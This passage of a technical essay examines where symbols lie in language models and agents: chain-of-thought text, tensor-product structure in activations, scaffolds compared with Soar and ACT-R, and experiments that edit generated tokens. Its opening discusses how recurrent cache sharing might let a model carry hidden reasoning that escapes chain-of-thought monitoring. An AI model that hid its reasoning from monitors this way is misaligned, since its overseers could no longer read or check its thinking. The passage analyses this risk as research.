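The limit on hidden paths depends on the network's design. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning that a pass sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. OpenAI says it has limited this looping, and that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping makes each pass deeper, but according to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a looped model doesn't normally carry more hidden information between positions than an ordinary transformer does.

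*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) explains a possible exception. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but has cache space for only five loops, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first stored. At the next token, the first loop reads a result from the sixth. Results never written as tokens can therefore pass from later loops to earlier ones at every token, and the depth of hidden computation grows with the length of the text.

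OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works. MBaert gave several models long chains of simple calculations with no reasoning tokens, and Astra did about three times as well as the next best, even on versions designed to rule out shortcuts. This doesn't show that Astra shares its cache in this way, because greater depth might be enough to explain the difference. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models.

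### Whether a private code is still a symbol system

Levy and colleagues see the tokens as two completely different kinds of thing: a means of communication when read as text, and part of a machine when used as state. But Newell and Simon's symbols were parts of a machine from the start, and an expression can designate something even if nobody outside the machine understands it.

By the 1976 definition, the "24" in the shifted list designates 14. If someone changes it to 25, the function's next output rises from 52 to 54, as it would if the previous Catalan number were 15. A function that computed with the numbers as written would have output 1,002 before the change and 1,024 after. An experimenter could therefore discover the encoding by changing the numbers and watching the output.

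The text can also be a symbol system without fully describing the computation that produces it, because expressions in a physical symbol system need not describe the processes that work on them. The tape of a Turing machine, for example, doesn't explain the rules the machine follows. Similarly, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can be an expression in a symbol system even though it contains no description of multiplication. Levy and colleagues' argument is a reason not to read a chain of thought as an explanation, but the text could still be a symbol system.

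This reply works only if we can state the code, such as "subtract 10", without referring to the network's weights. Suppose the amount to subtract depended on every earlier word, in a way that only the weights specify. Then "24" would not stand for any particular number, and we would have to interpret each whole text separately, much as in the table with one rule for every possible context. The steps between tokens also can't be too large. If the network did nearly all of a long argument in one pass and wrote only the conclusion, a description of the tokens would be accurate but would explain very little.

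The reply is less effective against Wenshuo Wang's argument. If a model would reach 50 whether or not it had written "51", the "51" designates nothing for the process that produces the answer, even though its English meaning is correct. The text is most plausibly a symbol system in the cases Wang concedes, where the procedure depends on what the model writes, and in calculations too long for the hidden paths. On tasks where Wang is right about the hidden states, any symbols used in the reasoning must be in the activations.

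## The case that the symbols are inside the network's activations

A model might use symbols to reach a conclusion even when it doesn't write the conclusion down. Some researchers think that a forward pass contains variables and structured expressions, made of activations instead of words. If so, the network has symbols as well as the text, and it is a mistake to contrast symbolic text with a subsymbolic network. But an expression has parts in a particular arrangement, and it isn't obvious how activations, which are lists of numbers, could have either.

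### How a vector can hold a structure

Suppose a network has a vector for each word and represents a phrase by adding the vectors. If "house" is (2, 1) and "boat" is (0, 3), then "house boat" is (2, 4). But "boat house" is also (2, 4), so the sum doesn't distinguish a boat to live in from a shed for boats. The network has to connect each word with its position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

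Smolensky, who also proposed the subsymbolic hypothesis, offered a solution called a tensor-product representation. It has a vector for each part of an expression, called a filler, and a vector for each position, called a role. To form the tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, we multiply every number in f by every number in r and arrange the results in a grid. The expression is the sum of these grids:

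E = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let the role "first word" be (1, 1) and the role "second word" be (1, −1). Then "house boat" works out as follows:

| Part of the phrase | Top row of the grid | Bottom row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| "house" as first word | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| "boat" as second word | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Sum, for "house boat" | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |

The grid for "boat house" has the rows (2, −2) and (4, 2), so the two phrases now differ.

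Reading a filler back is called unbinding. To find the first word of "house boat", we multiply the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the role vector (1, 1) and add the products. The top row gives 2 + 2 = 4 and the bottom row gives 4 − 2 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), which is "house". The same steps with the role vector (1, −1) give (0, 6) and then (0, 3), which is "boat".

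This recipe works because the two role vectors are at right angles. A slightly more general recipe is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others. Both need only multiplication and addition, which neural networks already do.

Smolensky first proposed these representations as a way to design networks. In 2024, he and others described an algorithm based on them that could explain how a transformer picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. Their work showed in theory that transformers can run this algorithm, but left open whether trained models use it.

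### Replacing a model's vectors with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks develop tensor-product representations without being designed to. They first guess which fillers and roles a network uses. They then fit a tensor-product equation to the network's vectors, with an extra step that turns the grid into a vector of the right length. Last, they replace the original vectors with the equation's and check whether the rest of the network still gives correct answers.

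In one simple case, ten networks had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. Each network encoded the whole list as one vector and produced the reversed list from it. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the substitute vectors gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. The method did badly when every letter had the same role. It also did worse with roles based on each letter's neighbors, even though that scheme had 729 roles and the successful one had only 21, so the success didn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

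The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. In all 25 layers, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for every token that varied from problem to problem with vectors computed from equations. In the best equations, each token's vector also holds information about all the earlier tokens, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With these substitutes, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on every task.

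Because the whole is a sum, an experimenter can edit one part. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues replaced the term for "polite" describing the object with the term for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually answered as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the term for 3 with the term for 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of edit, the model's answer fitted the edited problem 90.3% of the time on average. Geiger and colleagues require this kind of match between interventions before they call something an implementation, although the match here is imperfect.

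McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network had just memorized a separate code for every combination, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". They withheld some combinations when they fitted the equation, then tested it on those. If the codes were unrelated, the equation could match the leftover words to the leftover places only by chance, and with three of each it would be right one time in six. It did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The model's vectors therefore seem to combine reusable parts, as the expressions of a classical symbol system do.

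These experiments show more about how the model represents a problem than about how it solves one. The equation has a separate term for each number in −2 + 3 × −4 but no term for the product of 3 and −4, so the model still has to do the multiplication. The tasks are also simple enough for a short conventional program to do perfectly. The researchers had to guess the roles in advance.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are only approximately symbolic, much as Smolensky, one of the co-authors, argued in the 1980s. In one supporting experiment, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the period at its end. This network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the model's own vectors, but 96% from the equation's substitute vectors, which it had never seen in training. The researchers take this to mean that the model's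 vectors are a noisy version of a structure that the equation expresses cleanly. The equation has an advantage because it starts from the sentence itself and can restore words that the model's vector has partly lost. But the separate network could use the restored words only if it had learned to rely on the same structure.

### Attention heads that work with variables

A symbol system also needs processes that operate on its expressions. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such processes in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "cup tree cup, lamp dog lamp, fish moon". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "fish". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "moon". The words were random, so the model couldn't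 rely on which words usually go together. It got 95% of the problems right.

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that together solve the problem:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two. They pass on the position of the matching word but little about the word itself, so "cup" and "lamp" both become something like "A".
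2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use the examples to predict that the next item will also be an "A".
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that "A" stands for in the unfinished example and produce "fish".

The last step resembles how a conventional program uses a memory address to fetch the data stored there, which was Newell and Simon's model for designation.

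To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different parts. "Cup" ends both "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the output of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other, the model's scores shifted toward the answer that fitted the other pattern. Since the word was the same in both prompts, the heads must have passed on its part in the pattern. These scores came from only 20 prompts, but disabling heads gave further evidence. As the researchers disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

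The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a problem's content affects how well models reason about its form.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle to find out when such variables develop. They replaced the average activation for an A with the average activation for a B and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. Networks trained on 200 examples almost never switched, while those trained on 100,000 or more always did. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the rate was 5% for networks that learned two patterns and 95% for networks that learned ten.

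In another experiment, Li and Webb used some words only as A and the others only as B. The networks still solved new puzzles of this kind almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. The networks had evidently learned which words went with which answer, which doesn't require a variable. Good performance on a symbolic task is therefore poor evidence that a network contains symbols, and researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether it does.

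Attention was unnecessary, since a multilayer perceptron, which has none, also reached a flip rate of 100%. It reached 100% on a second task too, where the input might be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the answer is "tall". A model must do something similar in the coin problem when it uses "A" to find 17. In these networks, as in the large language models that Feng and Steinhardt studied earlier, a name and its attribute share an identifier that doesn't depend on the words.

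The small transformers solved the pattern puzzle differently from Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two groups of heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of a vector and rotated the vector, depending on the pattern, so that the right word ended up where the output layer would read it. A flip rate of 100% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experiment changes a variable that has only two values, like a thermostat's switch. The case for a symbol system is stronger in GPT-OSS, where researchers can change many parts of an expression and move them around.

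### Symbols in the problem or in the process

McCoy and Webb also co-wrote the more cautious paper by Griffiths and colleagues, which uses symbols to describe the problem being solved but treats the processes that solve it as subsymbolic. On this view, symbols still help explain a network's behavior because they describe what the network approximates.

Griffiths and colleagues knew of the heads that Yang and colleagues found, and they accept that some internal representations can be interpreted as symbol processing. They also point to a weakness in such results. In one well-studied case, a group of heads completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The group stops working after small changes in syntax that a person would hardly notice, and a general rule for such sentences would not fail so easily. Some of the group's heads do appear in other tasks,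 however.

Their argument was mainly about behavior, and they asked for a better understanding of what happens inside networks. The experiments on GPT-OSS provide some of that understanding and make it hard to maintain that symbols describe only the problem. If changing the role of "polite" inside the model changes its answer accordingly, roles and fillers are part of how it reaches the answer. McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbols matter for internal processing as well as for training.

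The cautious reading is still plausible for most of what language models do. Nobody has found a comparable equation for a model writing an essay or judging whether an apology is sincere. Even in grammar, McCoy and colleagues mention networks that often made mistakes with "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as the subject. They suggest that a network might learn structured vectors for the combinations it has seen but be unable to extend the structure to new ones. A classical symbol system could handle the new combinations because its rules for objects apply to any noun.

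### Whether symbols need digital hardware

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini raises a different objection in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, which is about brains and the hypothesis that people think in sentence-like representations. In the classical version, which he attributes to Newell and Simon among others, these representations consist of digits, discrete states of finitely many types that the system can reliably tell apart and arrange in a definite order. A system can sort things into categories without having digits. For example, walking, jogging and running are clearly different, but the nerve signals that control them vary by degrees. Piccinini concludes that the brain has no classical symbols, though it may well have language-like representations of a nonclassical kind. He regards language models as nonclassical too, partly because they encode information as continuous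 values and process it by operations such as matrix multiplication.

A computer stores each activation as bits, but those bits encode a number such as 0.37, and a word or a role is a pattern across thousands of such numbers. The symbols are therefore digital only if the patterns themselves behave like digits. A digital circuit removes small errors at every step by forcing its voltages back to 0 or 1. By this standard, the symbols in activations are close to digital but don't qualify, because the variables in Llama keep traces of particular words and edits to GPT-OSS fail about a tenth of the time.

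Two reviewers of Piccinini's essay suggested that a messy, graded system could run a digital one as a virtual machine. Piccinini answers that a virtual machine is a program stored in digital memory, which needs addresses and precise control, so they are assuming the hardware in dispute. This is a good answer if "virtual machine" is meant in the computer engineer's sense. However, a network can implement a procedure without storing it as a program. Geiger and colleagues' small network of continuous variables implements a three-step comparison this way. A symbolic procedure therefore does not always require digital hardware, although large language models have so far matched one only approximately.

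The 1976 definition requires an expression to consist of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another, though it doesn't mention digits in Piccinini's sense. A tensor-product representation fits this requirement awkwardly because more than one word can contribute to the same number. In the grid for "house boat", for example, both words contribute to the 4 in the bottom row. Changing one word can change every number in the vector. A defender can answer that addition is a physical relation too, and that the parts are real because each can be removed or replaced without changing the others. This seems reasonable, since the definition gives adjacency only as an example and otherwise concerns what a system can do with its expressions.

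Tokens, by contrast, easily meet Piccinini's standard. They come from a finite vocabulary, each is always distinguishable from the others, and their order is unambiguous. Piccinini describes a gray area between classical and nonclassical systems, which includes networks with digital inputs and outputs but nondigital operations in between. A language model that reads and writes its own text falls in this gray area.

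## The case that the symbol level is the program around the model: comparison with Soar and ACT-R

The scaffold of a language agent is ordinary software, so it is clearly digital. Its variables, files and instructions are symbols by any definition discussed so far. One could therefore say that the scaffold is the agent's symbol level, and that the model is a component the scaffold calls to choose the next step.

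Researchers in symbolic AI spent decades designing programs of this kind, called cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's tasks. Newell helped create Soar in the early 1980s, and the psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, mainly to model human behavior. Comparing them with language agents helps distinguish what a scaffold does from what it leaves to the model.

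### How Soar chooses a step

Soar's working memory holds the agent's current perceptions, goals and inferences. Each item is a triple, such as (order 7, weight, 26). The agent's skills are production rules, such as "if an order weighs more than 20 kilos, mark it as freight". Each rule has conditions that test working memory and actions that change it.

Many rule-based programs pick one matching rule at a time. As Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Soar fires all matching rules in parallel and chooses among *operators* instead. An operator is a step such as adding two numbers, looking up a fact or turning a robot. Separate rules propose operators, compare them and carry out the selected one. The decision cycle has five phases:

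1. Input adds new perceptions and retrieved memories to working memory.
2. Rules draw conclusions, propose operators and state preferences among them, until no more rules fire.
3. A fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Further rules apply the operator by changing working memory or preparing a command.
5. Output sends any commands to the motor system or to another module.

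Sometimes the agent has no operator to choose from, or has several and its preferences don't decide between them, or has selected one but has no rule for carrying it out. Each of these is an impasse. Soar responds by creating a substate, a workspace linked to the original problem, where the agent can plan, search its memory or divide the step into smaller ones. When the agent can decide again, Soar deletes everything in the substate except the result.

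Soar also learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces which facts of the original problem the result depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires at once and the impasse doesn't arise.

### The numbers beneath ACT-R's symbols

ACT-R allows much less in working memory than Soar does. It has a fixed set of buffers, for example one for the current goal and one for a retrieved memory, and each contains a single piece of memory, called a chunk. (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) One rule fires per cycle, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people.

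Numbers determine much of what happens. Each rule has a utility, learned from reward, which helps decide between rules that match. Each chunk in long-term memory has an activation, which is higher if the agent used the chunk often or recently. Leaving aside context and random noise, the standard equation is

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

where each t is the number of seconds since one use. For a fact used 4 and 100 seconds ago, the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. For a fact used once, 25 seconds ago, it is 0.2. Retrieval time is inversely proportional to this sum, so the second fact takes three times as long to recall. If its activation is too low, the agent can't recall it at all.

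*A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) describes ACT-R as an architecture with two levels, symbolic and subsymbolic. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) avoids the word "subsymbolic" because it can also refer to whatever implements the symbols, such as a neural network. He calls activations and similar numbers metadata, meaning data about the symbol structures. Both architectures have metadata, and in both a "wall" separates it from the agent's own knowledge. Rules can't test or directly change an activation, though an agent can raise one indirectly by rehearsing a fact.

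Researchers from several architectures, not only Soar and ACT-R, agree on an abstract design called the Common Model of Cognition. Its memories contain relations over symbols, annotated with numbers such as recency, probability and utility (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025, *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*).

So ACT-R already has a symbol level with numbers beneath it. An ACT-R agent uses those numbers to choose among facts and rules that are stored separately. If someone erased every activation and utility, the agent would still have its facts and rules but would choose badly among them. A language model's weights contain the rules as well as the preferences, so erasing the weights would erase both.

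### The language model as a store of rules

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, argue that a language model can take the place of the rule memory in such an architecture. Their framework, CoALA, starts from the earliest production systems, which rewrote strings of characters. A set of rules by itself only determines which strings one can reach. To get an algorithm, someone has to add control, a way of determining which rule applies when. One of their examples divides a number by 5. The number is a row of strokes, and the computer repeatedly applies the first rule on the list that fits:

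1. Replace a star and the five strokes after it with one stroke and a star.
2. If there is a star, stop.
3. Put a star at the front.

Given eleven strokes, the third rule adds a star and the first rule then applies twice. The result is two strokes, a star and one stroke, meaning 2 remainder 1. If the third rule came first on the list, the same three rules would add stars forever.

In this notation, a language model turns a text X into X followed by one of very many possible Ys, each with a probability set by the model's weights. Sumers and colleagues therefore call it a probabilistic production system and suggest that it needs the kind of control that Soar applies to its rules. They acknowledge that the model's "rules" are hidden in billions of parameters. The analogy is also loose because a Soar rule tests only a few items, whereas X here is the whole prompt, as in the table with one rule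 for every possible context.

CoALA takes its list of memories from Soar. *Working memory* holds variables that the scaffold keeps between calls to the model, and each prompt includes only some of them. *Episodic memory* stores past experiences and *semantic memory* stores facts. *Procedural memory* consists of the skills implicit in the model's weights and the procedures written in the agent's code.

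The agent's actions are either external or internal. External actions include moving a robot, asking a person and searching a website. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory, reasoning, which uses the model to update working memory, and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose and evaluate possible actions, then selects one and executes it.

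### One order in two systems

The shipping rules from earlier can serve as a test. Orders over 20 kilos go by freight, and freight orders need a loading dock. Suppose an agent can find out whether a customer has a dock by opening the customer's record or by sending an email. A 26-kilo order arrives from a returning customer.

Soar's input phase adds the order to working memory as triples, while a language agent's scaffold pastes the order into a prompt with the rules, the goal and descriptions of the two tools.

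Next, one Soar rule marks the order as freight, and two others propose opening the record and sending the email. The language model does the equivalent step by generating text, perhaps "26 is more than 20, so this order goes by freight. I need to find out about the dock." The text may mention both tools or only one.

If the Soar agent has no rule for comparing the two steps, it reaches an impasse and enters a substate. There it works out that this customer must have a record, and that checking a record takes a second while an email may take a day. It therefore prefers the record, which ends the impasse. A language model can't reach an impasse in this sense, because softmax gives every token a probability whatever the input. The model always produces something, even without a good basis for the choice. Here it writes a call to one of the tools.

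Soar then applies the operator and sends the command. The scaffold checks that the model's call names a real tool and has the right fields. It then runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

Afterwards Soar has a new rule to prefer checking the record over emailing if both steps are available and the customer has ordered before. The rule's conditions don't include the order's weight or the customer's name, because the reasoning in the substate never used them. The language agent keeps nothing for next time unless it saves a note such as "check the record before emailing", and the model then has to read and interpret the note each time.

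Now the customer reduces the order to 18 kilos. In Soar, the freight mark lasts only as long as the rule that created it still matches, so the mark disappears, and the two proposals with it. Only changes made by applying an operator remain, such as a record that an email went out. In the language agent, the text still contains "this order goes by freight", and the model has to give the new weight precedence. A programmer could prevent this by storing the shipping method as a variable and recalculating it, but then the shipping rule is in the code.

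| | Soar | ACT-R | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Triples in a working memory of any size | One chunk in each of a fixed set of buffers | Variables in the scaffold and the prompt built from them |
| What matches rules to it | Pattern matching; all matching rules fire | Pattern matching; one rule fires | Forward passes over the prompt |
| What resolves conflicts | A fixed procedure that reads preferences, or else an impasse | Learned utilities | Token probabilities and sampling, sometimes with code that scores the options |
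| What it learns, and where | Rules and their values, facts and episodes, each in its own memory | Rules and utilities, chunks and activations | Notes, records and code in files or databases; weights change only with further training |
| What is fixed by design | Memories, decision cycle, impasses, learning methods | Buffers, cycle, equations for activation and utility | The loop, tools and checks; the network and, during a run, its weights |

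### How much the code explains

The case for the scaffold is that it does things a model does unreliably or can't do at all. A file keeps its contents exactly. A program can overwrite a line, which a model that only adds tokens cannot. If the code requires a manager's approval for orders above a certain price, nothing the model writes can bypass that check unless the code has a bug. Programmers can describe all this without mentioning the weights, as Newell required of a level, and the description remains true when they replace one model with another. The theorem by Qiao and colleagues also supports this view, because it shows a fixed transformer with finite precision to be Turing-complete only as part of an agent with a memory and tools.

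In some agents the code also controls the reasoning. Sumers and colleagues describe Tree of Thoughts, in which the program has the model propose and evaluate several partial solutions, then selects which to pursue. Rosenbloom gives older examples from board games, where successful networks depended on an explicit search through possible positions.

The symbol level is most clearly the program around the model when a cognitive architecture is in charge. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a Soar agent does the planning and controls the robot. It calls a language model to translate between English and Soar's symbols and to supply common-sense knowledge. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system in which Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so Soar can handle the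 same situation later without the model. This is risky because chunking depends on reasoning in a substate always giving the same result. A language model's answers can vary, so an error it makes once could become a permanent rule.

Most language agents have the opposite arrangement, and their scaffolds explain less. Laird notes that Soar and ACT-R process almost all of an agent's data by its form, not its content. An agent's knowledge about heavy orders, for example, is in rules that someone wrote or the agent learned, not in Soar's C++ code. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) draws the same distinction between an architecture and its variable content, the knowledge and skills it needs to behave effectively.

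In Soar, the content is mostly symbolic too, so we can predict from the symbol level that the agent will open the record. In a typical language agent, the code corresponds to the architecture, but most of the content is in the weights. From the code, we can predict only that if the model writes a valid tool call, that tool will run. This prediction is exact, but it leaves out nearly everything we want to know about the agent's choice.

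Developers can move skills out of the network and into the program around it. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) observes that agents' procedural memory is mostly implicit in the weights or scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and scripts. It proposes storing procedures as a graph in which each transition between actions depends on the current state, so that the agent can retrieve and update them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes SkVM, a system that compiles skills into code, recompiles them after repeated failures and goes back to the model when the code doesn't work. The more of an agent's skills are stored as graphs or code, the more its symbol level resembles Soar's.

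### Notes, summaries and tools

Many current agents, especially those that write software, keep notes in files. A note might list what the agent has finished, what remains and which approaches failed. The file system stores the note exactly and lets the agent edit it, but the model determines what to write and how to use it later.

Agents also run out of room in the context window, which many scaffolds handle by *compaction*. When the text approaches the limit, the program has the model write a summary, then starts a new token stream from the summary and perhaps the latest few steps. The rule S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k)) doesn't hold then, because the program replaces the old text instead of extending it. The program sets the limit and deletes the old text, but the model selects what to keep.

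Compaction makes the text more important, because later forward passes can't use vectors computed from deleted tokens. Suppose many of the agent's earlier steps depended on the fact that a customer has no loading dock. If neither the summary nor a file mentions this, the agent loses the fact.

Soar has a similar reason to limit working memory, since rule matching becomes much slower as working memory grows. But Soar automatically stores a snapshot of its main working memory after every decision, and the agent can later retrieve a snapshot by describing part of it. A scaffold that archives the full text and lets the model search it works similarly, although the model has to infer that there is something to search for.

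In other respects, notes are cruder than the memories of a cognitive architecture. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA for distinguishing semantic from episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating. It argues that a finding about how well a training method works should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it turns into a lasting habit. A plain notes file stores both simply as lines of text.

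Some agents do have rules for recall. Sumers and colleagues describe Generative Agents, which rank memories by recency, importance and relevance. A formula gives recency, much as in ACT-R, but the language model scores importance, and relevance comes from comparing vectors. Even a single retrieval can therefore combine code with a network's output.

### When the scaffold is only a loop

A minimal scaffold runs the model, executes any command in the output, adds the result to the text and repeats until the model gives a final answer. ReAct, an early agent design, is close to this. In CoALA's terms, it has no long-term memory, and its decision procedure proposes an action without a separate step for evaluating alternatives. The same scaffold could run an agent that books flights or one that repairs software, so the difference between them can't come from the scaffold.

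The tools still matter because they execute instructions reliably. If the model writes a short Python program to add up a thousand invoices, the computer adds them exactly. But the model generated that program as text, and running it is interpretation in Newell and Simon's most literal sense. The computer is executing instructions contained in the text, so we can't assign the symbol system to either one alone.

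Without tools, the program around the model is only the loop that every language model needs to generate text, so any symbolic control has to be in the text or the activations. Whether the scaffold is the symbol level therefore depends on the agent. The scaffold is largely the symbol level in an agent that follows a programmed search, but hardly so in one that chooses its own next command.

### What agents still lack by the standard of Soar

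Fan and Lan compared ten older cognitive architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialized systems, as of July 2026. They found that storage, tools and execution loops were widely available, but distinguished storing a state from controlling what happens to it. For example, a checkpoint saves an agent's state so that it can resume later, but doesn't determine what should trigger a change of approach or what the change should be.

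Some of the specialized systems classify errors and choose a matching remedy, some can undo a failed branch of work, and some change their behavior after failures. None combines these abilities as Soar does. In Soar, a particular kind of impasse opens a protected workspace, the workspace returns a result, and the result becomes a rule that applies only under the conditions that justified it. GraSP, an agent system, turned out to close another gap the review had identified. It uses past success to select skills, checks each step, repairs failures locally, and replans if the repair doesn't work. One person made the review's ratings, and Fan and Lan call them provisional.

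Developers can imitate parts of Soar's design. Some experimental agents estimate their uncertainty and ask for help when it is high, which partly makes up for the lack of impasses. An agent can also give a subtask to a second copy of the model, which has its own token stream and returns only the result, much as a Soar substate returns its result and disappears.

The second technique could help an agent reason about hypothetical states without confusing them with reality, which Laird, Lebiere and colleagues argue an architecture must allow. Soar keeps hypothetical states in a substate. In a single token stream, only the wording separates "suppose the customer has a dock" from a statement that the customer has one.

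In a 2025 comparison, Rosenbloom judges that cognitive architectures have more of the mechanisms a mind needs, while systems built on language models cover a far wider range of problems because of their training data. He finds two main gaps in generative architectures, learning during use and deliberate reasoning, and says chain-of-thought prompting adds only "limited forms" of the second. This seems to underestimate models that developers have since trained to reason at length. The gap in learning remains, because an agent's weights don't change during use, even when its notes do.

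Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, suggest closing that gap by making a transformer one of the learning and memory components of an architecture such as Soar, and training it continuously on the agent's own experience. Its weights would then change during use, which would make the network more like ACT-R's activations and less like a fixed library of skills.

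Rosenbloom also thinks that asking for a symbolic explanation of a trained network raises a different question. Even a successful explanation, he writes, would give at best "a cognitive theory of the generative theory". An agent's scaffold involves no such second theory, because people can read the same program that runs.

### Rosenbloom's hybrid hypothesis

In the 2023 paper that reduced a symbol to an atom, Rosenbloom also proposed a successor to Newell and Simon's hypothesis: "Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action." In a hybrid system, symbols can have numbers attached, as in the Common Model.

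He gives two reasons for the change. Newell and Simon had supported sufficiency partly by pointing to the success of symbolic programs, but systems that calculate with probabilities or activations now do better on many tasks. They had supported necessity partly by pointing to the lack of successful alternatives, but neural networks have since succeeded. Under his broad definition of a symbol, those networks are evidence for the new hypothesis.

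A second hypothesis applies the same claim to cognitive architectures, where speed matters. A purely symbolic system can simulate any numerical calculation, but it may need many symbolic steps for each one. If a mind has to weigh probabilities as fast as it fires a rule, the simulation is too slow, and numerical calculation has to be built into the architecture. This is a good argument against building an agent entirely from rules, and both ACT-R and language agents are consistent with it.

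The broad definition doesn't help to locate an agent's symbols, since the scaffold, the text and the network all meet it. Rosenbloom mentions only one potential counterexample, which is that intelligence might depend on quantum effects. A narrower hypothesis would be that general agents need lasting, discrete symbols outside the network, in text or in files. A network that handled long and varied tasks without either would refute this hypothesis.

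## Do generated tokens stand for what they appear to say?

Whether the symbols are in the text, the activations or the scaffold depends partly on how the model uses the words it has written. If the text is a symbol system, later computation should use a written "51" as the number 51, or according to some other code that we can state. If the text only stores results, "51" might stand for something else, or might only give the network another forward pass.

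Experimenters can test this by editing a model's text. In the coin problem, a model that has written "A times 3 is 51" then subtracts 1 and gets 50. Suppose someone changes the 51 to 61, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the model writes 60, it is using the written number. If it still writes 50, it has either ignored the number or corrected it. If it writes some other number, such as 37, the edit has only disrupted the model. In the best experiments, the experimenters therefore work out the expected answer beforehand and count only that answer as a success.

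### Written values that work as variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model that they first trained on two tasks. In one, the model multiplies two numbers by the method taught in school, writing each digit and carry and then adding the partial products. In the other, it finds the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. It writes its steps as a second grid, which gives the largest sum for reaching each cell.

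With these steps the model was almost always right, but without them it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. Zhu and colleagues also trained it on multiplication texts with words such as "Calculate" and "carry" removed. It did about as well with only the numbers and symbols, although the texts were hard for a person to read.

They then changed one number in the full version of the text, deleted the rest and let the model finish. For example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, and they changed the first carry from 2 to 4:

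| Step | With the carry of 2 | With the carry changed to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | Write 1, carry 2 | Write 1, carry 4 |
| 9 × 7 = 63, plus the carry | 65: write 5, carry 6 | 67: write 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 = 28, plus the carry | 34: write 4, carry 3 | 34: write 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56, plus the carry | 59 | 59 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471. A disrupted model would be unlikely to produce exactly this number, so the model must have used the written 4 as a carry.

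On the grids, the expected response to an edit is sometimes no change. In one example, the best sum for a cell is 117, the cell's own 61 plus the 56 written for the cell to its left. The cell above it has only 20. Changing the 56 to 58 should turn the 117 into 119, but changing the 20 to 29 should leave it at 117, because 56 is still larger.

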